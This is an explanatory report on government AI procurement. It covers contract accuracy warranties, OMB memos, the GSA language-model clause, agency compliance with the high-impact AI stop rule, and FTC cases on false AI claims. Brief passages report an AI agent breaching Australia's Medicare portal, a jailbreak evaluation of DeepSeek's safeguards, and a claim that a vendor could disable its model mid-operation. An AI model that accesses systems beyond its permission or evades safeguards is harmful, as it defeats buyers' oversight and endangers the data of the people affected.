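A chatbot that passes a buyer's test in March may run on a different model by June if the vendor switches to a cheaper one or the developer retires the old one. If the contract does not cover accuracy, the buyer may have to keep paying for a product that has got worse.

### From a sales pitch to a promise

Suppose a vendor's brochure advertises "90% response accuracy" and the city signs the vendor's standard contract. Under US sales law, a specific factual statement about goods, unlike vague praise such as "industry-leading", can become an express warranty (a promise the seller must keep) if it forms part of the basis of the deal. But courts disagree about how far this law, which was written for goods, covers online software. Software contracts also commonly state that the signed document is the whole agreement and that the product's output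 may be wrong. Under those terms, the city would probably have no contractual promise of accuracy.

Buyers are safer if the contract includes the supplier's accuracy figure, but the protection depends on where the figure appears. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the terms that GSA, the federal purchasing agency, uses for commercial purchases. If parts of a contract conflict, the schedule of what the government is buying takes precedence, the supplier's own licence terms rank third, and the specification ranks eighth and last. A disclaimer in the licence could therefore override an accuracy figure that appears only in the specification, but not one in the schedule.

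GSA's terms also stop a supplier from materially changing its licence without the agency's agreement. The supplier can still replace the model, because doing so doesn't require changing the licence.

Six kinds of term would deal with most of this. For the housing chatbot, they might look like this:

| Term | What the contract could require | What the city gains |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | At least 87% correct answers to the city's own housing questions, and 80% in each language | A number to enforce |
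| Acceptance test | Housing officers mark answers to 500 questions that the vendor hasn't seen, and payment starts after a pass | A result before it pays |
| Audit right | The city or its expert can read the vendor's test records and repeat the tests | A check on the vendor's own figures |
| Notice of model changes | The vendor gives 30 days' warning before replacing the model | Time to test again |
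| Right to suspend | The city can switch the chatbot off at once and stop paying while it is off | No more wrong answers while the two sides argue |
| Termination | The city can leave with its data and a refund after two failed tests in a row | A way out that costs the vendor money |

A careful vendor wouldn't warrant 90% accuracy, even if the figure is true, because a chatbot with a true accuracy of 90% would get fewer than 450 of 500 questions right almost half the time by chance. If the pass mark is 435 (87%), that chatbot fails only about 1% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 84% passes about 4% of the time. But if the city repeats the test with new questions every month, the 90% chatbot has roughly a one in seven chance of failing at least once in a year. This is why the termination term above requires a second failure.

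A single failure disproves a containment claim, so the contract can instead specify what happens after one, such as how quickly the vendor must tell the city, who pays for the damage and which systems the chatbot loses access to.

### Two White House memos

In April 2025, OMB issued M-25-22, a memo on how US federal agencies should contract for AI. It applies to solicitations issued from about October 2025. The memo encourages agencies to test AI before awarding a contract. It also directs them to negotiate rights over data and intellectual property, and to protect themselves against lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too expensive. It favours performance-based contracts, in which the agency defines and measures the result it wants. An agency following this advice could write the 87% into its contract, but it would have to choose the measure and the number itself.

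OMB's later memo, M-26-04, concerns how large language models answer. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB issued it on 11 December 2025 to carry out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Under the memo's two "unbiased AI principles", models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must be neutral and nonpartisan.

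The truthfulness principle is about the closest thing in federal purchasing policy to a general rule on capability. An agency could test for it with questions that have known answers. But every language model gets some facts wrong, so no supplier could meet the principle if an agency read it literally, and OMB doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Neutrality is even harder to test because two reasonable evaluators can disagree about which of two answers is neutral.

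M-26-04 requires agencies to get enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complies, though they shouldn't ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights. OMB acknowledges that a reseller will often know less about a model than its developer does, and that the agency may depend on the developer's willingness to help.

### The GSA clause

GSA turned parts of this policy into a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation. A class deviation changes an agency's purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. The clause applies to GSA solicitations issued from 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

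GSA's language model clause covers fewer purchases than its June draft did. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data is "submitted directly to or produced by the LLM". An agency's benefits chatbot would meet both conditions. A payroll program with a small AI help button probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor's use of AI in its own back office. The clause also leaves out older predictive tools, such as hospitals' sepsis models, because they aren't language models.

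The clause is most specific about when a contractor must notify the government of a change. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports most of these deadlines, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports the seven-day one.

| Event | Contractor's deadline |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days' written notice beforehand |
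| A change that materially weakens guardrails or performance, or makes output more biased | 7 days |
| The developer announces that it is retiring the model | 5 business days after the developer's notice |
| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
| An incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

Thirty days is long enough to repeat the housing test, since marking 500 answers at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. The seven-day duty bears most directly on suppliers' claims, because a contractor that sold a product as accurate and well guarded must tell the agency when it becomes materially less accurate or less well guarded.

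The word "materially" is hard to apply without a baseline score. An agency that recorded 90% when it bought the product can argue that 80% is a material drop. Without a recorded score, an agency has nothing to compare a new result with, and in practice the contractor will decide what is worth reporting. The contractor may also miss a change in its own product when a developer adjusts the hosted model it uses.

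Agencies can test a model without waiting for a notice. Under the clause quoted by FedScoop, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. An agency could use this right to run its own questions every month, but it doesn't have to. Agencies that struggle to find data scientists for a purchase are unlikely to find them for monthly tests afterwards, and the clause has no general pass mark for judging the results.

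GSA's final text gives the government a stronger power to suspend use than its June draft did. The draft let the government stop using a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which could have led to arguments about whether there was a performance issue and whether the contractor had fixed it. Under the final text, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time", so an official who distrusts a product can stop its use without proving that a claim was false.

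Suspension protects the public but doesn't compensate the agency. The executive order behind M-26-04 called for contracts that charge vendors for the cost of removing a model if the agency terminates because the vendor broke the rules. GSA capped that liability at 25% of the affected order, so a contractor would owe at most $500,000 for removal on a $2 million order and 25 cents on a $1 order. Federal News Network quotes a GSA official, Laura Stanton, saying that agencies could license leading models for $1 or less, under GSA arrangements that 43 agencies had joined by December 2025.

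### Who answers for the developer's model

The company that signs a GSA contract often doesn't own the model it is selling. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*, which discusses the March draft, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for its AI developer's compliance with the whole clause, although its only agreement with the developer was a click-through contract that it couldn't negotiate.

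GSA's final clause passes duties down to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, had argued for this over the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The rule is sensible for protecting data but works badly for performance. A developer whose model runs on a vendor's servers may never touch government data, so it may owe nothing under the clause, even though it knows the most about what the model gets wrong.

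The prime contractor remains responsible for vetting its AI subcontractors, but accounts differ on how hard it must try. Legal 500 describes a duty to "conduct due diligence". FedScoop reports that the June draft called for "due diligence" and that the contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. MeriTalk's paraphrase combines the two as "best efforts to conduct due diligence". This is probably the best reading, because due diligence is a task and best efforts is a level of effort, so a clause can require both.

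The proof that the government will accept matters more than the contract's wording. According to Legal 500, contractors may use subcontractors' attestations and existing material to show that the subcontractors can handle government data. The existing material can include audits, certificates or approval under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. FedRAMP approval involves an outside assessment, but a contractor could also meet the duty by collecting signed statements. None of this evidence has to include an accuracy test.

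BSA, the software industry group, had asked GSA to limit suppliers' duties on unbiased output to "commercially reasonable efforts". It also wanted GSA to exempt companies that merely provide access to commercial models, arguing that they would probably be unable to comply. That argument describes the market fairly, but it also suggests that in some sales no one can vouch for the model, which is a reason for the buyer to test it.

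### Firm duties for data, softer ones for answers

Under the clause, contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data, must not train models on it without express permission, and must delete it when the contract ends unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. These duties do cover one kind of containment claim, the common promise that a customer's data will not leak or end up in someone else's model. A single violation can put the contractor in breach.

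On accuracy, the contractor promises only "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions properly. The LLM could give many wrong answers without the contractor breaking that promise, as long as the contractor had taken reasonable care. For a vendor that didn't train the model, reasonable care might mean choosing a well-known model and instructing it to admit uncertainty. An agency that wants to hold a supplier to a claim of 90% accuracy has to add that figure to the contract.

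The final clause drops most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people and become a pretext for refusing a supplier. If so, the clause might change which supplier an agency chooses for reasons unrelated to whether the product works.

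The clause partly addresses containment. Suppliers must provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", and a system that takes several steps must give the government a summary of the steps it records. An agency could use these to see that an agent had opened a file it shouldn't have, and to stop the agent. But the supplier still hasn't promised that the agent can't open the file. The incident deadline also wouldn't have covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, even if a US agency had owned the portal, because OpenAI's agent wasn't serving a customer.

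GSA's first draft AI clause would have weakened suppliers' limits on how their systems are used. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The draft followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which had restricted military uses of its models. GSA removed the ban on refusals in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The episode shows that buyers don't always want a supplier's limits to hold, especially limits on their own use.

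### Model clauses in Europe and in US cities

The EU's model clauses for buying AI come closer to holding a supplier to its claims. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published them in 2023, based on terms the city of Amsterdam had written for its own purchases, and revised them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns the Act's duties on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy into promises to the buyer, and gives the buyer a right to audit. The buyer and supplier fill in annexes, including one on accuracy. A lighter version covers other systems.

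A contract based on the model clauses can give the buyer a direct legal claim against the vendor and access to evidence that the AI Act makes available only to regulators. It can do so now, before the Act's high-risk duties start.

The model clauses leave out acceptance, payment and liability, so the parties need other terms to settle whether the buyer can refuse to pay if accuracy falls short. A city that attached the clauses to a vendor's standard terms might get a detailed promise about accuracy but find the vendor's liability limited to one month's fees.

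Private companies have templates as well. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), written by a group of technology lawyers, has separate clauses for a high-risk provider's duties on data, record keeping, technical documentation and the information it gives to deployers. Like the EU's model clauses, these help most if someone at the buyer will read the documents.

In the United States, the GovAI Coalition offers local governments a vendor agreement to attach to contracts. A city could also attach the vendor's completed FactSheet and have the vendor warrant that its answers are true. This would achieve little with most of the sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, because a vendor that wrote "high accuracy" has promised almost nothing. Vendors might also write less if they knew their answers would be enforceable. A city would probably learn more by getting the answers first and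 then negotiating a specific accuracy figure.

It is unclear how many signed contracts include either set of clauses, since both are voluntary and negotiators can delete any term a vendor dislikes. Researchers could estimate this by checking whether published AI contracts from a group of cities each include an accuracy figure, an audit right and a remedy.

GSA's clause is better evidence that contract terms have changed, because contracting officers must include it in new solicitations that meet its conditions. It will reach older contracts more slowly. Koses's memo lets officers add new terms to an existing contract at their discretion and "with appropriate consideration", meaning the government must give something in return. MeriTalk reports that GSA will make bulk updates to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

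### Purchases that skip the negotiation

New terms only help if somebody negotiates a contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. In the conventional process, a city publishes a solicitation, scores the bids and negotiates a contract with the winner, and staff can ask for evidence or add a term at each stage. But much of the AI that the employees described had not gone through this process.

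Small purchases can bypass a city's AI contract terms. Cities set a spending threshold below which a department can buy without a competition, often with little more than a quote or a payment card. AI subscriptions can fall below that threshold, and the employee who buys one usually accepts the vendor's standard terms by clicking a button. Even if the city's lawyers have a good AI addendum, the employee may never have seen it.

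A small city can save months of work, and may get a lower price, by buying on a contract that another government has already negotiated. But the terms reflect the first government's needs and the date it signed, so a city that joins a 2023 contract in 2026 may get no AI terms.

In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Schedule. State and local governments can buy from the Schedule too, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Once GSA updates those contracts, a city using them could benefit from terms it could not have won by itself, provided that the protections for the "Government" extend to the city's orders. The city still wouldn't get a promise about answers to its residents' housing questions, since GSA has no reason to negotiate one.

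The seven-city study is qualitative, so it can't show what share of AI purchases avoid negotiation. The employees interviewed oversee AI purchasing and could only describe purchases they knew about, which suggests that the interviews missed some of the smallest ones.

A city could require its payment-card office to block AI products that aren't on an approved list, and put its terms into the contracts for the products on that list. One negotiation would then cover many small purchases, but staff would have a reason to use free accounts that don't appear in any purchasing record.

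### What happened when the Pentagon relied on self-attestation

Suppliers may not meet a contract's requirements if nobody checks. From the end of 2017, US Defense Department contracts required contractors that held sensitive but unclassified defence information to meet 110 security requirements published by NIST. The contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that they weren't consistently putting the requirements into practice.

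The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In December 2023 the department proposed the programme's rules, which it finalised in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2025). A separate rule putting the requirement into contracts followed in September 2025, almost eight years after the original deadline.

Under CMMC, companies that hold only basic contract information still assess themselves every year. Most companies with more sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years, and the government assesses the few that handle the most sensitive work. A company without the required status can't win the contract, which is a stronger purchasing condition than anything in the GSA clause.

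This approach would be easiest to copy for the data terms in AI contracts, because they resemble the security requirements that CMMC covers and FedRAMP already has assessors. Accuracy is much harder, because no single test suits every AI product the way one list of requirements applies to every defence contractor at the same level. An assessor could check that a vendor had run a test and reported the result honestly, but only if the buyer had put that test in the contract.

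GSA would also need legal authority, because its acquisition regulation can't require a certification from contractors unless federal law allows one. As a smaller step, GSA could require outside evidence from subcontractors only when an error could do serious harm, and keep accepting attestations otherwise.

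## Rules that make a government stop using an AI system

US federal agencies must stop using some AI systems if they haven't tested and assessed them, even if staff like the product. GSA's contractual right to suspend a language model is weaker because officials can choose whether to use it. The testing rule seems to have ended few uses of AI so far. Governments gave up AI products more visibly in two other cases, the bans on DeepSeek and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

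### Two memos and a deadline that moved

The rule began in March 2024 with OMB's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, agencies had to adopt the practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, though they could ask for an extension.

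Agencies had identified 227 such uses by December, and 206 of them (91%) received extensions of up to a year, according to Burgan's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), the official account by the federal chief information officer, described these as extensions in "select cases". It also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses. Both figures can be right, because a use that lacked a single practice still needed an extension.

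The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was further along by its own account. DHS (2024) counted 29 of these uses in operation, of which 24 already complied. FedScoop reported that OMB approved short extensions for five. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*, DHS had asked for more time for tools including Babel, which monitors social media. An extension let an agency keep using and paying for a tool it would otherwise have had to switch off.

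In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new deadline was 3 April 2026, 16 months after the original one. M-25-21 merged the two categories into high-impact AI but kept most of the practices. For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment
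- write an impact assessment, which an agency employee who did not help develop the system must review
- monitor it for problems and train its operators
- provide human oversight, a way for affected people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to comment

If a use of AI doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This may not end the purchase, because the agency could, for example, switch off the AI feature in a case-management system and keep paying for the rest.

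The rule applies to suppliers' claims mainly through its testing requirement. An agency that can't see inside a product may query it and record the answers, or send test data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results. The impact assessment must also compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, a baseline that suppliers' accuracy figures often lack.

OMB's memo M-25-21 sets no minimum performance level for high-impact AI. Agencies must have a plan to stop using systems that aren't "performing at an appropriate level", but they decide what level is appropriate. An agency could comply while using a benefits chatbot that gives many wrong answers, if it tested the chatbot, wrote down the result and had an official sign to accept the risk. It would have to stop using a much better chatbot if nobody had done the paperwork. The memo creates no rights for the public,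 so no outsider can force an agency to act. OMB can ask for records, but the memo sets no penalty for an agency that ignores the deadline.

### Ways to keep a system running

An agency can avoid the practices by getting a waiver, running the system as a pilot, or deciding that it isn't high-impact.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make the decision personally, put it in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and review it every year. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) calls this test more permissive than the one in the 2024 memo. That looks mistaken, since FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* quotes the same wording from the earlier policy.

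Langevin points out that the pilot exemption in Vought's memo is new. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must approve it, and people should be able to opt out where possible. The memo doesn't set a maximum number of users or months, so an agency could run a large pilot for a long time before anybody objected.

Reclassification depends on the words "principal basis" in the definition of high-impact AI. Some uses, such as diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects, are presumed to be high-impact. An official can overturn the presumption by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation.

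Under M-25-21, an AI system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", but an agency can still easily argue that a person makes the real decision. For example, if a program ranks tips from the public and investigators read the top 50 each day, the investigators choose whom to pursue, but the program's ranking determines which tips nobody reads. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

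Guidance can also take whole groups of uses out of the high-impact category. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't qualify, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

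### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the AI risk management deadline and compared their answers with the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
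| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, without saying how many; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked a completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
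| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to terminate anything; its inventory had no risk labels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory |

The clearest breach of the stop rule is at the EPA, which listed a high-impact system as deployed without all the safeguards. The agency told FedScoop that it was still checking its uses and would take any corrective action needed.

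The agencies that gave no update by the deadline matter most. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count built from OMB's published data, lists 114 high-impact uses at Justice, 55 at DHS and two at Health and Human Services. That is 171 of the government's 445, so for more than a third of these uses, the public could not tell at the deadline whether the agency complied. One was Mobile Fortify, an app DHS agents use to photograph people and identify them by face. DHS had by then been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, and it posted an update months later. FedScoop reported that a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology called the update "puzzling and uneven".

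In about 20 compliance plans from 2025, no agency reported approving a waiver. By April 2026 FedScoop had found one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a tool that finds lessons learned in documents. The department had waived the independent review even though it labelled the tool not high-impact, so it probably didn't need the waiver.

The many blanks in the inventories suggest that agencies didn't meet the requirements, despite the lack of waivers. Relabelling is also easier than a waiver because it doesn't need the chief AI officer's personal decision or a yearly review, and it removes all the practices at once.

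### What the inventories can and can't show

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 445 (12.3%) were high-impact. The comparable figure for 2024 in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) was 351 uses (16.5%). That is higher than the 227 Burgan reported because agencies added entries after December.

NASA accounts for some of the fall in the share, although the fall looks like relabelling. NASA reported 425 uses in 2025, up from 18 in 2024, and told FedScoop that it had started listing research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so the rest of the fall needs another explanation.

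Brookings made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. Of those that carried a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained a risk label. Agencies also put 110 uses into a new category for those presumed high-impact but judged not to be.

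These decisions are hard to judge from outside. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* traced four uses that Health and Human Services had flagged in 2024, and none had kept its label. One is a Palantir system that handles information about the parents of children separated from their families. The department said it dropped the label because the tool only extracts key facts from notices. That may be true, but an error could still matter a great deal if staff relied on those facts to find a parent.

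In 2024, another entry, for reports about the safety of children released from the department's care, described a tool that would recommend which reports staff should read first. The similar 2025 entry doesn't mention setting priorities. If the department dropped that function, rather than only rewriting the description, it reduced what the AI does, and that counts as an effect even though the department didn't withdraw a product.

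Evidence on safeguards is also limited. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information, though that figure probably predates VA's update. AI Analytics found that agencies left about 71% of the safeguard fields blank, but its count includes uses that aren't yet deployed, for which agencies don't have to fill in those fields.

The safeguard fields wouldn't reveal a supplier's false claim even if agencies completed them all. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies answer a multiple-choice question on whether they have tested the system, but they don't report the test score, the supplier's advertised figure or the gap between the two.

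### Which retirements the rule can explain

The inventories list 314 retired uses, about 9% of the total. OMB doesn't ask why an agency retired a use, so the data don't distinguish abandoned experiments from systems that failed a safety test. Agencies had to submit the inventories before the April deadline. Some may have retired systems early because they expected to miss that deadline, but most of the 314 were never likely to be high-impact.

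VA's four AI uses are the best candidates for cases where the rules made an agency stop using a system. All four were high-impact and in operation, and VA took them out of service around the deadline, which exempted them from the requirements. FedScoop doesn't name them or say which ones VA retired and which it moved back to pre-deployment. A system in pre-deployment can return to use once the agency finishes its tests.

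Even these four may be ordinary turnover. OMB counts a use as retired only if it was in the previous year's inventory. That inventory had 2,133 entries, so agencies dropped roughly 15% of them in a year. At that rate, VA would have lost about three of its 94 deployed high-impact uses in the ten weeks between the January inventories and the April deadline. The comparison is rough, since the inventory also includes experiments, which are probably easier to drop than working systems. But four is too few to show that the rule made a difference.

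Labor and NASA come closer to naming the rule as the reason, because both said they had stopped or removed uses that didn't meet it. Neither told FedScoop how many uses or which products were involved. State's retired pilot is weaker evidence, because pilots can be exempt and a spokesperson said the department hadn't decommissioned anything.

None of these agencies published a finding that a product was less accurate or less well contained than its supplier had claimed. VA's decision to drop SoKAT, which GAO uncovered, predated both memos and came with a clearer reason than any of the 2026 retirements.

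### How to separate stopping from relabelling

The best evidence that an agency has stopped using an AI system comes from outside the inventory, such as an end to payments for the AI feature, closed staff accounts or a return to an older process. A system that keeps its users, budget and function is still in use, even if its label in the inventory has changed.

Estimating the rule's effect also requires a comparison group, to show how many systems agencies would have stopped using without the rule. Ordinary uses at the same agencies are the obvious choice, because they face the same budget cuts and staff losses but are not subject to the stop rule.

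Researchers should group uses by the label they had before the deadline. Suppose an agency has 100 high-impact uses and 200 ordinary ones in January. By April it has retired eight of the high-impact uses and six of the ordinary ones, and relabelled another 20 high-impact uses as ordinary. The number of high-impact uses in operation has fallen from 100 to 72, but most of that drop is relabelling. The retirement rates are 8% and 3%, so the rule explains about five retirements, and the other three would probably have happened without it. Grouping the uses by their April labels would raise the high-impact retirement rate to 10% (8 of 80), because relabelling shrinks that group.

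This comparison assumes that agencies would otherwise have retired systems in both groups at the same rate. High-impact systems may be harder to drop because agencies rely on them, or easier because they attract criticism. Data from several quarters before the deadline would help show which. The 110 uses presumed high-impact but judged not to be are more like the high-impact ones, but they make a poor comparison group because agencies chose which uses to put there and may have picked those that would have failed.

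Removing a label is not always evasion. The Energy Department may have been correcting a mistake when it removed the label from Copilot, because Copilot helps staff write documents and emails. Outside reviewers could check such changes by applying the definition to the entries again without knowing what the agency decided. Disagreement on a few cases would be normal, but if the reviewers restored the label mostly to systems with missing safeguards, that would suggest the agencies were avoiding the rule.

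### The bans on DeepSeek

Governments acted much faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025, Texas, New York, Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries barred DeepSeek from government devices or networks. Officials were mainly worried about data. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' information in China, where the authorities could demand access. Officials were objecting to something DeepSeek had disclosed, so the bans didn't depend on catching it in a false claim.

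The US government's evaluation can't have prompted those bans, because CAISI published it at the end of September 2025, almost eight months after Australia acted. Its jailbreak result also concerns the model's safeguards rather than where the data goes.

CAISI's evaluation is more relevant to deciding whether an agency may download DeepSeek's models and run them on its own computers. Doing so deals with the worry about data stored in China but leaves the weak safeguards in place, and an official could cite CAISI's result as a reason to refuse. The early bans probably did more to stop people using DeepSeek than to stop agencies buying it, because the app was free.

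### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic lost government business because it would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems.

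Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under a separate procurement law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the government may treat a domestic supplier this way.

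The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over permitted uses of Claude, not a failed test. Anthropic's limits on use were a kind of containment commitment, and the Pentagon objected to them because it expected the company to enforce them. The government also argued in court that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during military operations, which Anthropic denied it could do. A technical inspection of the installed system could have examined whether this was possible, but it would not have addressed the original disagreement over use. An agency that replaced Claude with a rival model changed suppliers, but not because anyone had found the rival more accurate or better contained.

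## Penalties for false claims about AI

A buyer whose contract has no accuracy figure has no warranty to enforce and little basis to sue, but a regulator can still act against the supplier for its advertising. In the United States this job falls mostly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and to state attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws. Neither approves claims in advance. In one FTC case, some buyers got the right to leave their contracts early, and the supplier published how many did.

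### Evidence before the advertisement

The FTC has long treated a factual advertising claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it at the time. An advertisement can therefore break the law even if its claim turns out to be true. If the vendor of the housing chatbot advertised "90% response accuracy" in March but first tested the product in June, a June score of 91% would not excuse the March advertisement.

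The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), from its case against the scanner maker Evolv, defines the "competent and reliable evidence" a company needs. The term means tests, studies or other work that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. There must be enough of it, judged against all the other relevant evidence, so a vendor that ran five tests couldn't rely on the one good result.

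A company's own staff can do this work if they are qualified and objective. The company doesn't have to publish the evidence or show it to buyers, so in practice only the FTC is likely to see it, after the agency has become suspicious.

The standard for performance claims is also less settled for AI than for older products. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects the FTC to want information about a model's testing and training, but notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still being developed. A vendor and the FTC could disagree in good faith about whether 50 test questions are enough to support a claim.

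Workado sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed this accuracy for all types of text from generative AI programs. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could only classify academic writing effectively, and that it was 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text. Random guessing would average 50%.

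Workado's accuracy figure could have been correct for student essays and still misled someone checking a blog post. The FTC ordered the company to stop advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company can still sell a weak detector if it describes the product honestly.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv makes walk-through scanners called Evolv Express, which it markets as an AI-powered alternative to metal detectors. According to the FTC, more than 800 schools in 40 states used them, and schools made up half of the company's business. The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024.

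| What Evolv advertised, according to the FTC | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| The scanners detect all weapons | They missed several, reportedly including a seven-inch knife that somebody used to stab a student in October 2022 |
| They ignore harmless personal items | Laptops, binders and water bottles set them off |
| They give fewer false alarms than metal detectors | After the stabbing, the school raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate reached 50% |
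| They cut labour costs by 70% | Evolv told schools that a more sensitive setting might need extra staff, and suggested adding conveyor belts |

Several of these claims might have been defensible individually. The scanner's sensitivity can be turned up to catch more weapons or down to reduce false alarms, like the alert threshold on a hospital's sepsis model. A supplier could quote the detection rate from one setting and the false alarm rate from another, but a school can only run one setting at a time.

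Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, show that its scanners flagged 33,515 potential threats in 145,460 scans over seven months. Of those threats, 123 were weapons, so staff faced about 272 alarms for each weapon found. The records can't show how many weapons the scanners missed.

The FTC's other charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi. Evolv had advertised the centre's report as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

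NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of a test report on Evolv's weapons scanner. The 25-page public version showed the scanner doing fairly well. A 52-page version, released by mistake in response to a public-records request, gave a detection rate of 58% for knives. A buyer who asked for independent assurance would have received the shorter version. It would have helped to ask who designed the test and whether the testers had written a longer report.

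### The order and the right to cancel

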